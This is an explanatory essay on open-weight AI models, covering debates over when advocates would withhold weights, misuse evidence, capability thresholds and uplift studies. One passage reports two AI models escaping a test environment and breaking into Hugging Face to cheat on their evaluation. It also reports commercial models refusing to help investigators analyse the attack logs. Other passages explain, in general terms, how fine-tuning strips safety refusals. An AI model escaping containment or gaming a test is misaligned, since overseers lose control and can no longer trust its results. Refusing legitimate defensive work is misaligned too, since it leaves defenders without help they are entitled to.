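# Support for open-weight AI with stated limits: when advocates of openness would withhold a model, and whether that helps coordination

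## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. The download contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, which means the company keeps the weights and sells access. For several years researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models, because publication brings real benefits but nobody can undo it. Some supporters of publication accept no exceptions, while others favour it on principle but announce conditions under which they would withhold a model.

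### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A modern language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs enormous numbers of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are numbers stored in files, which cost next to nothing to copy.

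Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Someone who wants help reading X-rays can fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape how a model responds to people. Human raters mark answers as good or bad, and training adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. This kind of training is largely why chatbots decline to help with weapons. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training, so many people who could never build a leading model can still alter one.

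When a company offers a model as a service, the weights stay on machines that the company controls. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), so every request and answer passes through the company's systems. The company can filter requests and answers, keep records, ban accounts or replace the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service without giving them the weights. If the weights are published, users can download them and run the model on their own or rented computers, with no further involvement from the developer.

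People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. Mozilla, which advocates open AI, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none provided the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. This matters little for most of the dangers, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model.

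### The properties of an open release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the benefits and risks of openness to the same five properties: wider access, easier customization, local use, no way to withdraw the model, and little ability to monitor it.

Published weights can reach more people than the developer intends. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies soon circulated on file-sharing networks. The largest models still need expensive hardware and some skill to run. Users can customize a model more than any company's service allows, by fine-tuning it however they like or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. A hospital or bank can also run a model locally, so it can process confidential records without sending them to anyone.

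Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released later that year and downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can remove a model's files, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

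A developer also cannot monitor what people do with a model on their own machines. But cloud companies that specialise in hosting open models know which models they are running, so Kapoor and colleagues think some monitoring is possible there.

Of the five properties, irreversibility is probably the main reason anyone would set conditions in advance. A developer can keep a model closed and publish it next year, but can't undo publishing it too early.

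### Why a trained refusal does not last

Developers protect models in two main ways. They use separate programs to filter requests and answers, and they train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters. The learned refusals are stored in the weights, which the user can change, so further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make the job sufficiently laborious.

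Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken its refusals, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues also point out that most misusers need no skill of their own, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

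Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences afterwards, because further training cannot simply restore knowledge the model never had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering was ten times more effective than such defences against malicious fine-tuning. However, one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss had little effect, and a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. In computer security, the knowledge needed for attack and for defence overlaps so much that researchers do not yet know whether filtering can separate them.

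Users also find wordings that get past a closed model's refusals, and fine-tuning through the company's service can weaken those refusals. But the company can notice these problems and fix them.

### The case for publishing

Research is the least disputed benefit of publishing weights. Scientists who study what happens inside a model need its weights, and so do outsiders who want to check a developer's safety claims. Companies regularly retire closed models, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used them, whereas a downloaded model stays as it was. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, relies on open weights for some of its own safety research. However, researchers also need the training data to find out where a bias came from or whether a model had already seen the questions on a test.

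Published weights also let small firms compete without paying for the original training, and push prices down. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares DeepSeek's open V4-Pro with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, which has similar ability on short security tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model cost $12.50 per task and the open one $0.28. The competition is mostly among businesses that build on models, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that openness will do much to weaken the handful of companies that dominate chips and computing.

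A third argument concerns power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will and will not do for every user in every country. Once the weights are public, others can set different rules or serve people whom the developer ignored. Mozilla's example is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It works under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models could enable acute misuse if developers open them, and that others could concentrate a great deal of power if developers keep them closed.

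Publishing a model's weights gives users more control over their tools. A firm that builds a product on a closed model depends on a supplier that can change the model, raise the price or end the service. A firm with its own copy decides when the model changes. A small enough model also works offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phones without a signal.

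### The main dangers

The main fear in discussions of open weights is that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Models can explain procedures, find the fault in a failed experiment and supply some of the practical knowledge that people usually learn in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Those protections included filters on requests and answers, which a user with the weights can bypass by running the model alone. The size of the danger is uncertain. An attacker still needs equipment, restricted materials and practical skill, and researchers who try to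 measure the effect directly may break laws or treaties on such weapons.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in a break-in. The developer could find this out because the attacker was using its service. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in its series on *Open-weight models*, that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and close holes, and with open weights they can do so on their own systems. It isn't settled which side gains more, and the answer may depend on who gets the ability first.

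### How far open models trail closed ones

That last point makes the gap between open and closed models important. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open model's score on a combined index of tests. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap would be longer, because developers also have stronger models that they have not released.

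The gap between open-weight and closed models has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026. The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI researcher Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3's cyber scores in October 2026 matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for the preceding model, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

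AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws. At the measured pace, an ability that worries a closed developer today could appear within about half a year in a model that anyone can download, unless the developers of open models withhold it.

### Stated limits

A stated limit is a condition, announced in advance, under which a supporter of openness would withhold a model's weights. These limits come in three kinds, and one policy can combine them.

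Under a capability limit, the developer names a level of dangerous ability, such as serious help with a biological weapon, and does not publish a model that reaches it. Tse and colleagues argue for setting that level lower for open models than for closed ones, because filters and account bans won't stop people who want to misuse an open model.

A developer applying a marginal-risk limit asks how much danger a release would add to what closed models, existing open models and other technology already pose. A model that only offers what people can easily get elsewhere adds little danger, however capable it is. The decision can therefore change over time, since weights that a developer should withhold in March may add almost no danger by September if a rival has released a similar model.

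A limit by readiness delays publication until preparations are complete, for instance until testers have finished their work or defenders have had time to repair vulnerable software. Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. The company first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

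## Who supports openness without limit, and who names one

Some advocates of open weights believe that no capability of a model justifies withholding its weights. Few of these unconditional advocates put it so bluntly. They usually argue that governments should regulate something other than the model, and their argument leaves no point at which a developer should withhold the weights. Several people with a reputation for the unconditional view also accept restrictions elsewhere.

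### Regulate uses, and fear the monopoly

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the fullest version of the argument in July 2023, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. The essay responds to a white paper, many of whose authors were connected to OpenAI and Google, that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models. Howard (2023) argues that large AI models, like computers and pens, are general-purpose tools that nobody can make incapable of harm. He concludes that a regulator who insists on safety can get it only by keeping the model itself from the public and letting people use it through a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

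The people inside the company still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Howard expects everyone else who wants power to steal the weights or train a rival model. Training one cost around $100 million in 2023, which many large companies and most governments could afford. The rules would keep the strongest models from ordinary people, while criminals, states and big firms would have them anyway. He fears that such a wide gap in power would end in violence or subjugation.

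Howard's argument gets stronger as models improve, so it leaves no room for a capability limit. The same abilities that make publishing a model frightening also make a monopoly on it frightening. He writes that if AI stalls, licensing will have been unnecessary but tolerable, whereas if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, exclusive control of it will be most dangerous.

He wants rules on how AI is used instead of rules on models, and none of his proposals would restrict publishing weights. He argues that a model only calculates numbers until someone connects it to something, so the law should hold people liable for the harm they do with it and regulate high-risk applications such as medicine. He would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks beforehand in some cases. He would also protect the places where misuse turns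 into physical harm. If someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, governments should secure the printers, which he calls a big job but a much smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

Others made the same case at the time. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral objected to the European Union's plan to regulate general-purpose models. He pointed out that the law bans malware but not the C programming language, which people can use to write it. Howard has since extended his position to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. In a June 2026 thread that Willison also reproduces, Howard wrote that he would rather open the process up to as many people as possible than slow it down.

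Howard's argument is weakest on catastrophic misuse. Liability deters people who expect to have to pay damages, and safety rules for medical software apply to companies that a regulator can find, but neither does much to stop someone who wants to kill thousands of people. For that case, Howard relies on laboratories and infrastructure being secured in time. He thought there was time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts that by July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. These employees may be wrong about the danger, but Howard's premise that society can wait and learn now needs a defence that it did not need in 2023.

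### The case since the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 brought the argument about defenders to the front. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, to cheat on their evaluation. Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. Commercial American models refused to help because the logs contained live attack code and the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the exposed credentials in-house.

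Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has used the episode ever since to argue that defenders need models they control. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that the main danger was asymmetry, meaning that a handful of private companies hold the powerful models, as Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reports. By November he was saying that the risk of an AI catastrophe was close to zero and that the real danger came from closed development, according to Sina's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026).

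His proposal for regulation separates weights, APIs and finished applications, which he compares to steel, car parts and cars. He points out that governments crash-test cars but leave steel alone. Existing law on health, finance and employment already covers the applications. API providers have customers and terms of service and can watch for abuse, so a regulator can hold them to account. Weights have no users until someone builds on them, and restricting them would stop attackers but also laboratories adapting a model for rare diseases.

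The comparison with steel is incomplete because model weights are much closer to a finished product than steel is. A capable model can carry out an attack with little more than a program that lets it run commands, while steel can't do so with a few added tools. The gap between weights and a finished product also shrinks as models improve.

Delangue does concede some restrictions. He wants companies to disclose any cyberattack their AI agents carry out and the steps that led to it. In a 2023 interview with TIME, he said that Hugging Face's community standards keep harmful models from spreading, and that developers can use the site to share a model with a chosen group, for example for research only. So he accepts that some models should not circulate freely, at least on his own platform. He does not tie these limits to any level of dangerous ability, and in his 2026 statements he argues against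 restricting weights as such.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, drew the same lesson from the break-in. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) compares a model to a hammer, whose good or harm depends mostly on who holds it, and accuses some developers of stoking fear to hamper their open competitors. He still thinks models should refuse certain requests, such as detailed directions for hurting people or for clearly criminal acts. Such refusals achieve little in an open-weight model, because a user can train them away. Ng does not address what to do about a model whose refusals won't hold, though anyone who wants them to hold has to decide.

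The break-in is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate defenders at a bad moment, but weaker evidence that open weights favour defence overall. Hugging Face needed a model to read logs, and one some way behind the best closed models was good enough. A closed provider could also offer vetted defenders a version that refuses less. But Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, points out in a July 2026 post on his blog, antirez, that open-source maintainers left out of such programmes can't find all of their own bugs, while well-resourced attackers can get access or train an open model further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more than defenders, though neither he nor Sanfilippo offers measurements.

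### The open letter of July 2026

The largest public statement for open weights is NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose first published version is dated 24 July. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it described as a rival to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reports that policymakers in Washington responded by raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. The signatories do not mention China or Moonshot in the letter.

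The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who says he co-wrote the letter, made it his first post on X. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has a longer list of names that also includes Amazon, SpaceX and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group known for training and publishing open models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Anthropic had not, and replied that it had never advocated a ban.

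Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. In the one passage on danger, they grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", chiefly the developer's loss of control. They then reject prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They later ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

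The word "premature" implies that a restriction could one day be timely, but the signatories don't say how to recognise when. The closest they come to a trigger is demonstrated harm. A government that took this literally would wait until someone had done damage with an open model, and by then people all over the world would have copies of it.

In August the essayist Scott Alexander, who describes himself as neutral on open weights, made a respectable case for waiting for a warning before acting, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He argues that governments rarely act before a disaster and readily overreact after one, so advocates of safety should spend their influence on early action only where the first warning would come too late. Alexander thinks hacking doesn't justify early action, because criminals would do some billions of dollars of damage and a ban would follow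 long before society collapsed. He expects a warning even with biological weapons, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and most such attacks so far have killed nobody. He admits that attempts may be so rare, and progress so fast, that no small attack happens before AI makes attacks far more effective.

A ban after the first attack would stop later releases but would not remove the model the attacker used. That may be tolerable for hacking, since defenders can repair software and the next attack will probably resemble the last, but it is much less tolerable for a weapon that spreads. The standard of demonstrated harm therefore suits dangers that start small and that people can recover from, but the signatories do not limit it to those.

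The letter also says little about what signatories would do with their own models. It concerns government policy, so a company can sign it without publishing anything. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models, and signing did not commit them to change that. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, launched three days later with SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines among its founding members, also leaves its members free to keep their models closed. In announcing it, Nvidia wrote that the world needs both closed and open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Counting signatures is therefore a poor way to find unconditional advocates. One later signatory, Interconnects AI, was the business of a writer who had described a possible red line for open models three months before.

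### Supporters who name a condition

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and offered it only to selected partners. Some commentators concluded that nobody should ever publish the weights of a model that capable. Nathan Lambert, who covers open models in his newsletter Interconnects, replied with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. The article mostly defends openness, but he acknowledges a chance that cyber abuse is a red line, in which case publishing text models above some level of ability would be "morally grey".

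The condition is tentative. He does not say where the level lies, and he gives reasons for caution about setting one. People expected open text models to do unacceptable harm through disinformation at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and the fear passed. He writes that image models did cross a line, when anyone could use open ones to make sexual deepfakes of real people. Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. He guesses, though with much uncertainty, that a model the size of Mythos would need roughly a hundred high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day. A bored teenager could not afford that, but a criminal group or a government could.

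Before anyone acts, Lambert wants to know whether open models are keeping pace in cybersecurity, and how much of the world's important software can be repaired by defenders with early access to a model like Mythos. Epoch AI's October estimate of the cyber gap helps answer the first question. If open models keep up and the repairs fall short, Lambert would consider monitoring, and if necessary regulating, specific abilities in narrow fields. He rejects a general national ban either way, because another country would build the best open models and gain influence over the technology.

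Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, a widely used open-source system for running websites, gives a more exact condition. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es in July 2026, he places himself firmly in the open-weights camp. Like Delangue, he thinks in terms of cars and layers of regulation. He says responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice: the developer for testing and release, the product builder for what the system may access, and the user for deliberate misuse. But he takes this principle further than Delangue does, arguing that if a model made catastrophe much easier, its publication could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

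Buytaert would let a government block a model's publication only on clear evidence that release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. He had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached this point, but believed one eventually would.

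A restriction that merely moved access to another country would fail his second requirement, and the leading Chinese developers are only a few months behind the best closed models. So one government acting alone could seldom show that blocking a domestic release would keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long. The condition is specific, but it might almost never be met without some agreement among countries.

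*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 proposal for releasing models in tiers, instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. Developers would share more capable models where they had demonstrated safety, and would withhold or restrict them where threats were credible. When the evidence is thin, as it usually is with a new model, Buytaert's rule leads to publication, while the tiered proposal leads to restricted access.

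Other supporters would restrict something other than publication, and Sanfilippo would restrict training data. He thinks AI could cause human extinction, but he ranks open weights as the mildest of the risks. He argues that developers publish open models after testing them, and usually after similar closed models have been on sale for a while, whereas a single employee could leak a closed model that nobody had prepared for. Once models become dangerous enough in biology, he thinks developers can remove the relevant science from the training data and still publish something useful. He also wants an international body to judge whether models are safe, because he doesn't think any company should decide that alone.

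Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, values open models that run on consumer hardware as a counterweight to corporate or military dominance of AI, CoinGape reports. He also warns against rushing towards superintelligence. As an emergency measure, he proposes the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if a serious threat emerges, Bitcoinist reported in January 2025. This would leave published weights in place but make most of the machines for running and training large models unavailable. Since nobody can recall weights, hardware is one of the few things left to restrict after a mistaken release. Howard shares Buterin's fear of concentrated power but considers control over computing the worse danger, because he thinks it would require surveillance of personal computers.

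| Holder | Main reason for openness | Stated limit on publishing weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Howard | Exclusive control of AI concentrates power | None; would regulate uses and secure infrastructure |
| Delangue | Defenders and researchers need models they control | None by capability; his platform excludes models that break its standards |
| Ng | Openness exposes problems and helps defenders | None; models should refuse some requests |
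| Signatories of the NVIDIA letter | Competition, customer control, security | None named; oppose "premature restrictions" |
| Lambert | A ban would hand influence to other countries | Possibly, above some unspecified level of cyber ability |
| Buytaert | Independence from a few suppliers | When release makes catastrophe much easier and blocking it would help |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Scientific and public value | When threats are credible |
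| Sanfilippo | Defenders need access; the worst risks lie inside closed labs | None; would remove dangerous biology from training data |
| Buterin | A counterweight to concentrated power | None; would cut computing power in an emergency |

### Telling a principled limit from a commercial one

Companies can profit from stating a limit or from having none. A company with a strong new model may earn more by keeping the weights and selling access, and citing danger sounds more respectable than citing money. Nvidia, however, sells more chips when more people run models. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, adds that open models help Nvidia avoid depending on a few large customers who might design their own chips. Hugging Face hosts the models that Delangue does not want restricted, and Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced that Nvidia had agreed in September to buy Hugging Face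 for about $12.9 billion.

Axios suggested that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights, but this rule is less reliable than it sounds. Closed developers stood to gain most from a crackdown on open models, yet OpenAI and Google signed the letter against one. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may have signed for commercial reasons too, out of fear of a government that decides which models companies can sell. If self-interest can explain both signing and refusing to sign, we can't use it to judge which limits are sincere, and examining the limits themselves is more useful.

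Timing is one clue to whether a stated limit is sincere. A developer who announces a limit years before building a model that could reach it gives up nothing at the time, but others can quote the announcement later. A limit first announced on the day a company decides to withhold a valuable model may be an excuse.

It also matters whether a developer keeps to its limit when release would be profitable. Publishing weights can win customers for a cloud service or weaken a competitor who charges for access, so withholding a model in that position is fairly good evidence of principle. A developer whose reasons for publishing don't depend on profit will also keep releasing models below the limit after closing them has become more profitable.

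Finally, a limit should be specific enough for someone else to check whether the developer has kept it. That means naming the dangerous ability, the test for it and the baseline for comparison, because a promise to publish "where safe" can justify any decision.

By these standards, the individuals are credible but hard to test. Lambert and Buytaert had no frontier model to sell when they stated their conditions, so neither could use the limit to justify closing a model for profit. For the same reason, neither has had to give anything up for it. Lambert's condition doesn't specify a level. Buytaert's has a clear structure but still needs a way to measure "much easier".

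Outsiders often cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest drives a company's decision about releasing a model. They rarely see the full results of internal tests, and they never see the revenue the company would have earned from the choice it did not make. The same action can also serve both motives. Z.ai's gradual release of GLM-5.3 gave defenders time to prepare, and it also made Z.ai the only seller of the model for a period.

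A model's danger and its commercial value tend to increase together. A model good enough at programming to find serious security holes is also good enough for businesses to pay for, so a company is likely to reach its capability limit at about the time when closing its models becomes commercially attractive. Meta, whose chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had championed open release, is the most prominent case. A developer could separate the safety motive from the commercial one by letting independent testers confirm the danger before it withheld the weights, or by also declining to sell the model's dangerous abilities through its own service.

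## Limits set by capability: serious help with weapons

Independent testers can confirm that a model has reached a developer's limit only if the developer has defined that limit. A developer defines a capability limit by setting a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it withholds the weights. Most published thresholds concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biological weapons get the most attention because one that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than the attacker reaches directly.

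Companies that keep their models closed wrote most of these thresholds, and reaching one doesn't usually stop them from selling the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company deploy a model that reaches High, the lower of two danger levels, once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The same threshold would restrict an open developer much more, because filters and account bans cannot protect a downloaded model. The developer would have to withhold the model or somehow remove the dangerous ability from it.

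### The parts of a threshold

A phrase like "serious help with a biological weapon" doesn't specify who gets the help, what they are trying to do, how much the help improves their chances, or what tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that help people make existing types of weapons. The Anthropic column below follows *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions.

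| Part | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, High level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets help | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Novices, meaning anyone "with a basic relevant technical background" |
| With what | Creating or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and deploying it | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
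| How much | "Significantly" | Meaningfully |
| Compared with what | The definition names no baseline | Tools available in 2021 |

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. Small differences in wording can matter. If a model could guide a graduate through making a known agent but could not help spread it, the model would reach OpenAI's threshold. It arguably would not reach Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment.

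The threshold probably depends most on whom the model is assumed to help. A novice needs help with nearly every step, so a model must be very capable before it changes the outcome. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A threshold based on such people would therefore stop a release earlier than one based on novices. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so a model has to offer something they could not easily do themselves. Anthropic added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

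Many developers are vague about which attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the published policies of twelve companies. Amazon's threshold for these weapons concerns someone who is not an expert in the subject. Microsoft distinguishes people with a science education from people with a doctorate, and four companies describe no attacker. Testers need to know how much time and money the imagined attacker has to decide whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. Major developers of open models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such descriptions, although they cannot reverse a release.

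The second part, the task, separates known weapons from new ones. OpenAI's High level covers models that make existing routes to severe harm easier, and its higher level, Critical, covers models that could create unprecedented routes. A developer who withheld weights only at Critical could publish a model that helps amateurs copy a known pathogen.

Neither company puts a number on "significant" or "meaningful" help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, sets a numerical threshold. In the study, volunteers wrote attack plans and experts graded them. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and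 when they used it to revise a plan they had already written. These cut-offs are partly arbitrary, but another team can apply them and check the result.

The last part is the baseline, which OpenAI fixes at 2021, before chatbots became common. This keeps the threshold from moving as AI improves. If the company instead compared each new model with the best one already on sale, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release appearing to add much. A comparison with models already released measures marginal risk instead.

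### What human trials have found

Written tests cannot settle whether a model has reached such a threshold. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares thirteen open-weight models on a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, while the median expert scored below 31% on questions from their own field. Reflection's model, Beam, scored highest, yet the company judged that it had only a limited effect on the risk of biological weapons. A model can outscore experts and still add little to that risk if answering questions is a small part of making a weapon.

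Human uplift studies test this more directly by giving some people access to AI and others only ordinary tools, then comparing how well they do. The largest laboratory study so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, these novices attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in and received goals but no instructions. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off.

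Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

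The trial is decent evidence that models in mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they gave no help. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A later review of the participants' chats and notebooks weakens a common reading of the result, that tacit knowledge (the practical skill people acquire by doing laboratory work) still protects against misuse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a step where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces, but many of them had also ordered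 extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Bad advice therefore caused some of the failures that had seemed to come from poor laboratory skill. The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

That doesn't prove a repeat of the trial would find a large effect, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it is a good reason not to assume the 2025 result holds for current models. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

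In 2025, AI was already making a large difference to how well novices did biology tasks on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

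The Amazon study tested planning, which lies between answering questions and working in a laboratory. Its 527 participants had little training in the relevant science. Some planned with a model that Amazon had not yet released, some with an ordinary search engine, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for radiological weapons but none for biological or nuclear ones. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans, but not enough to count as material uplift.

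The same study shows that a decision to withhold weights can depend on the choice of measure. The experts also rated the model's instructions, and Gupta and colleagues had set a threshold of at least 10% of sampled conversations reaching expert level. The model met this threshold in all four fields, with 19% in biology and 69% in chemistry. A developer who withheld weights whenever a model could teach like an expert would have withheld this one on biological grounds, while one who asked whether people made better plans would have found no biological reason to. Amazon trained the model further to reduce the radiological problem and updated its content filter. When retested, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but neither remedy would be dependable in an open-weight model.

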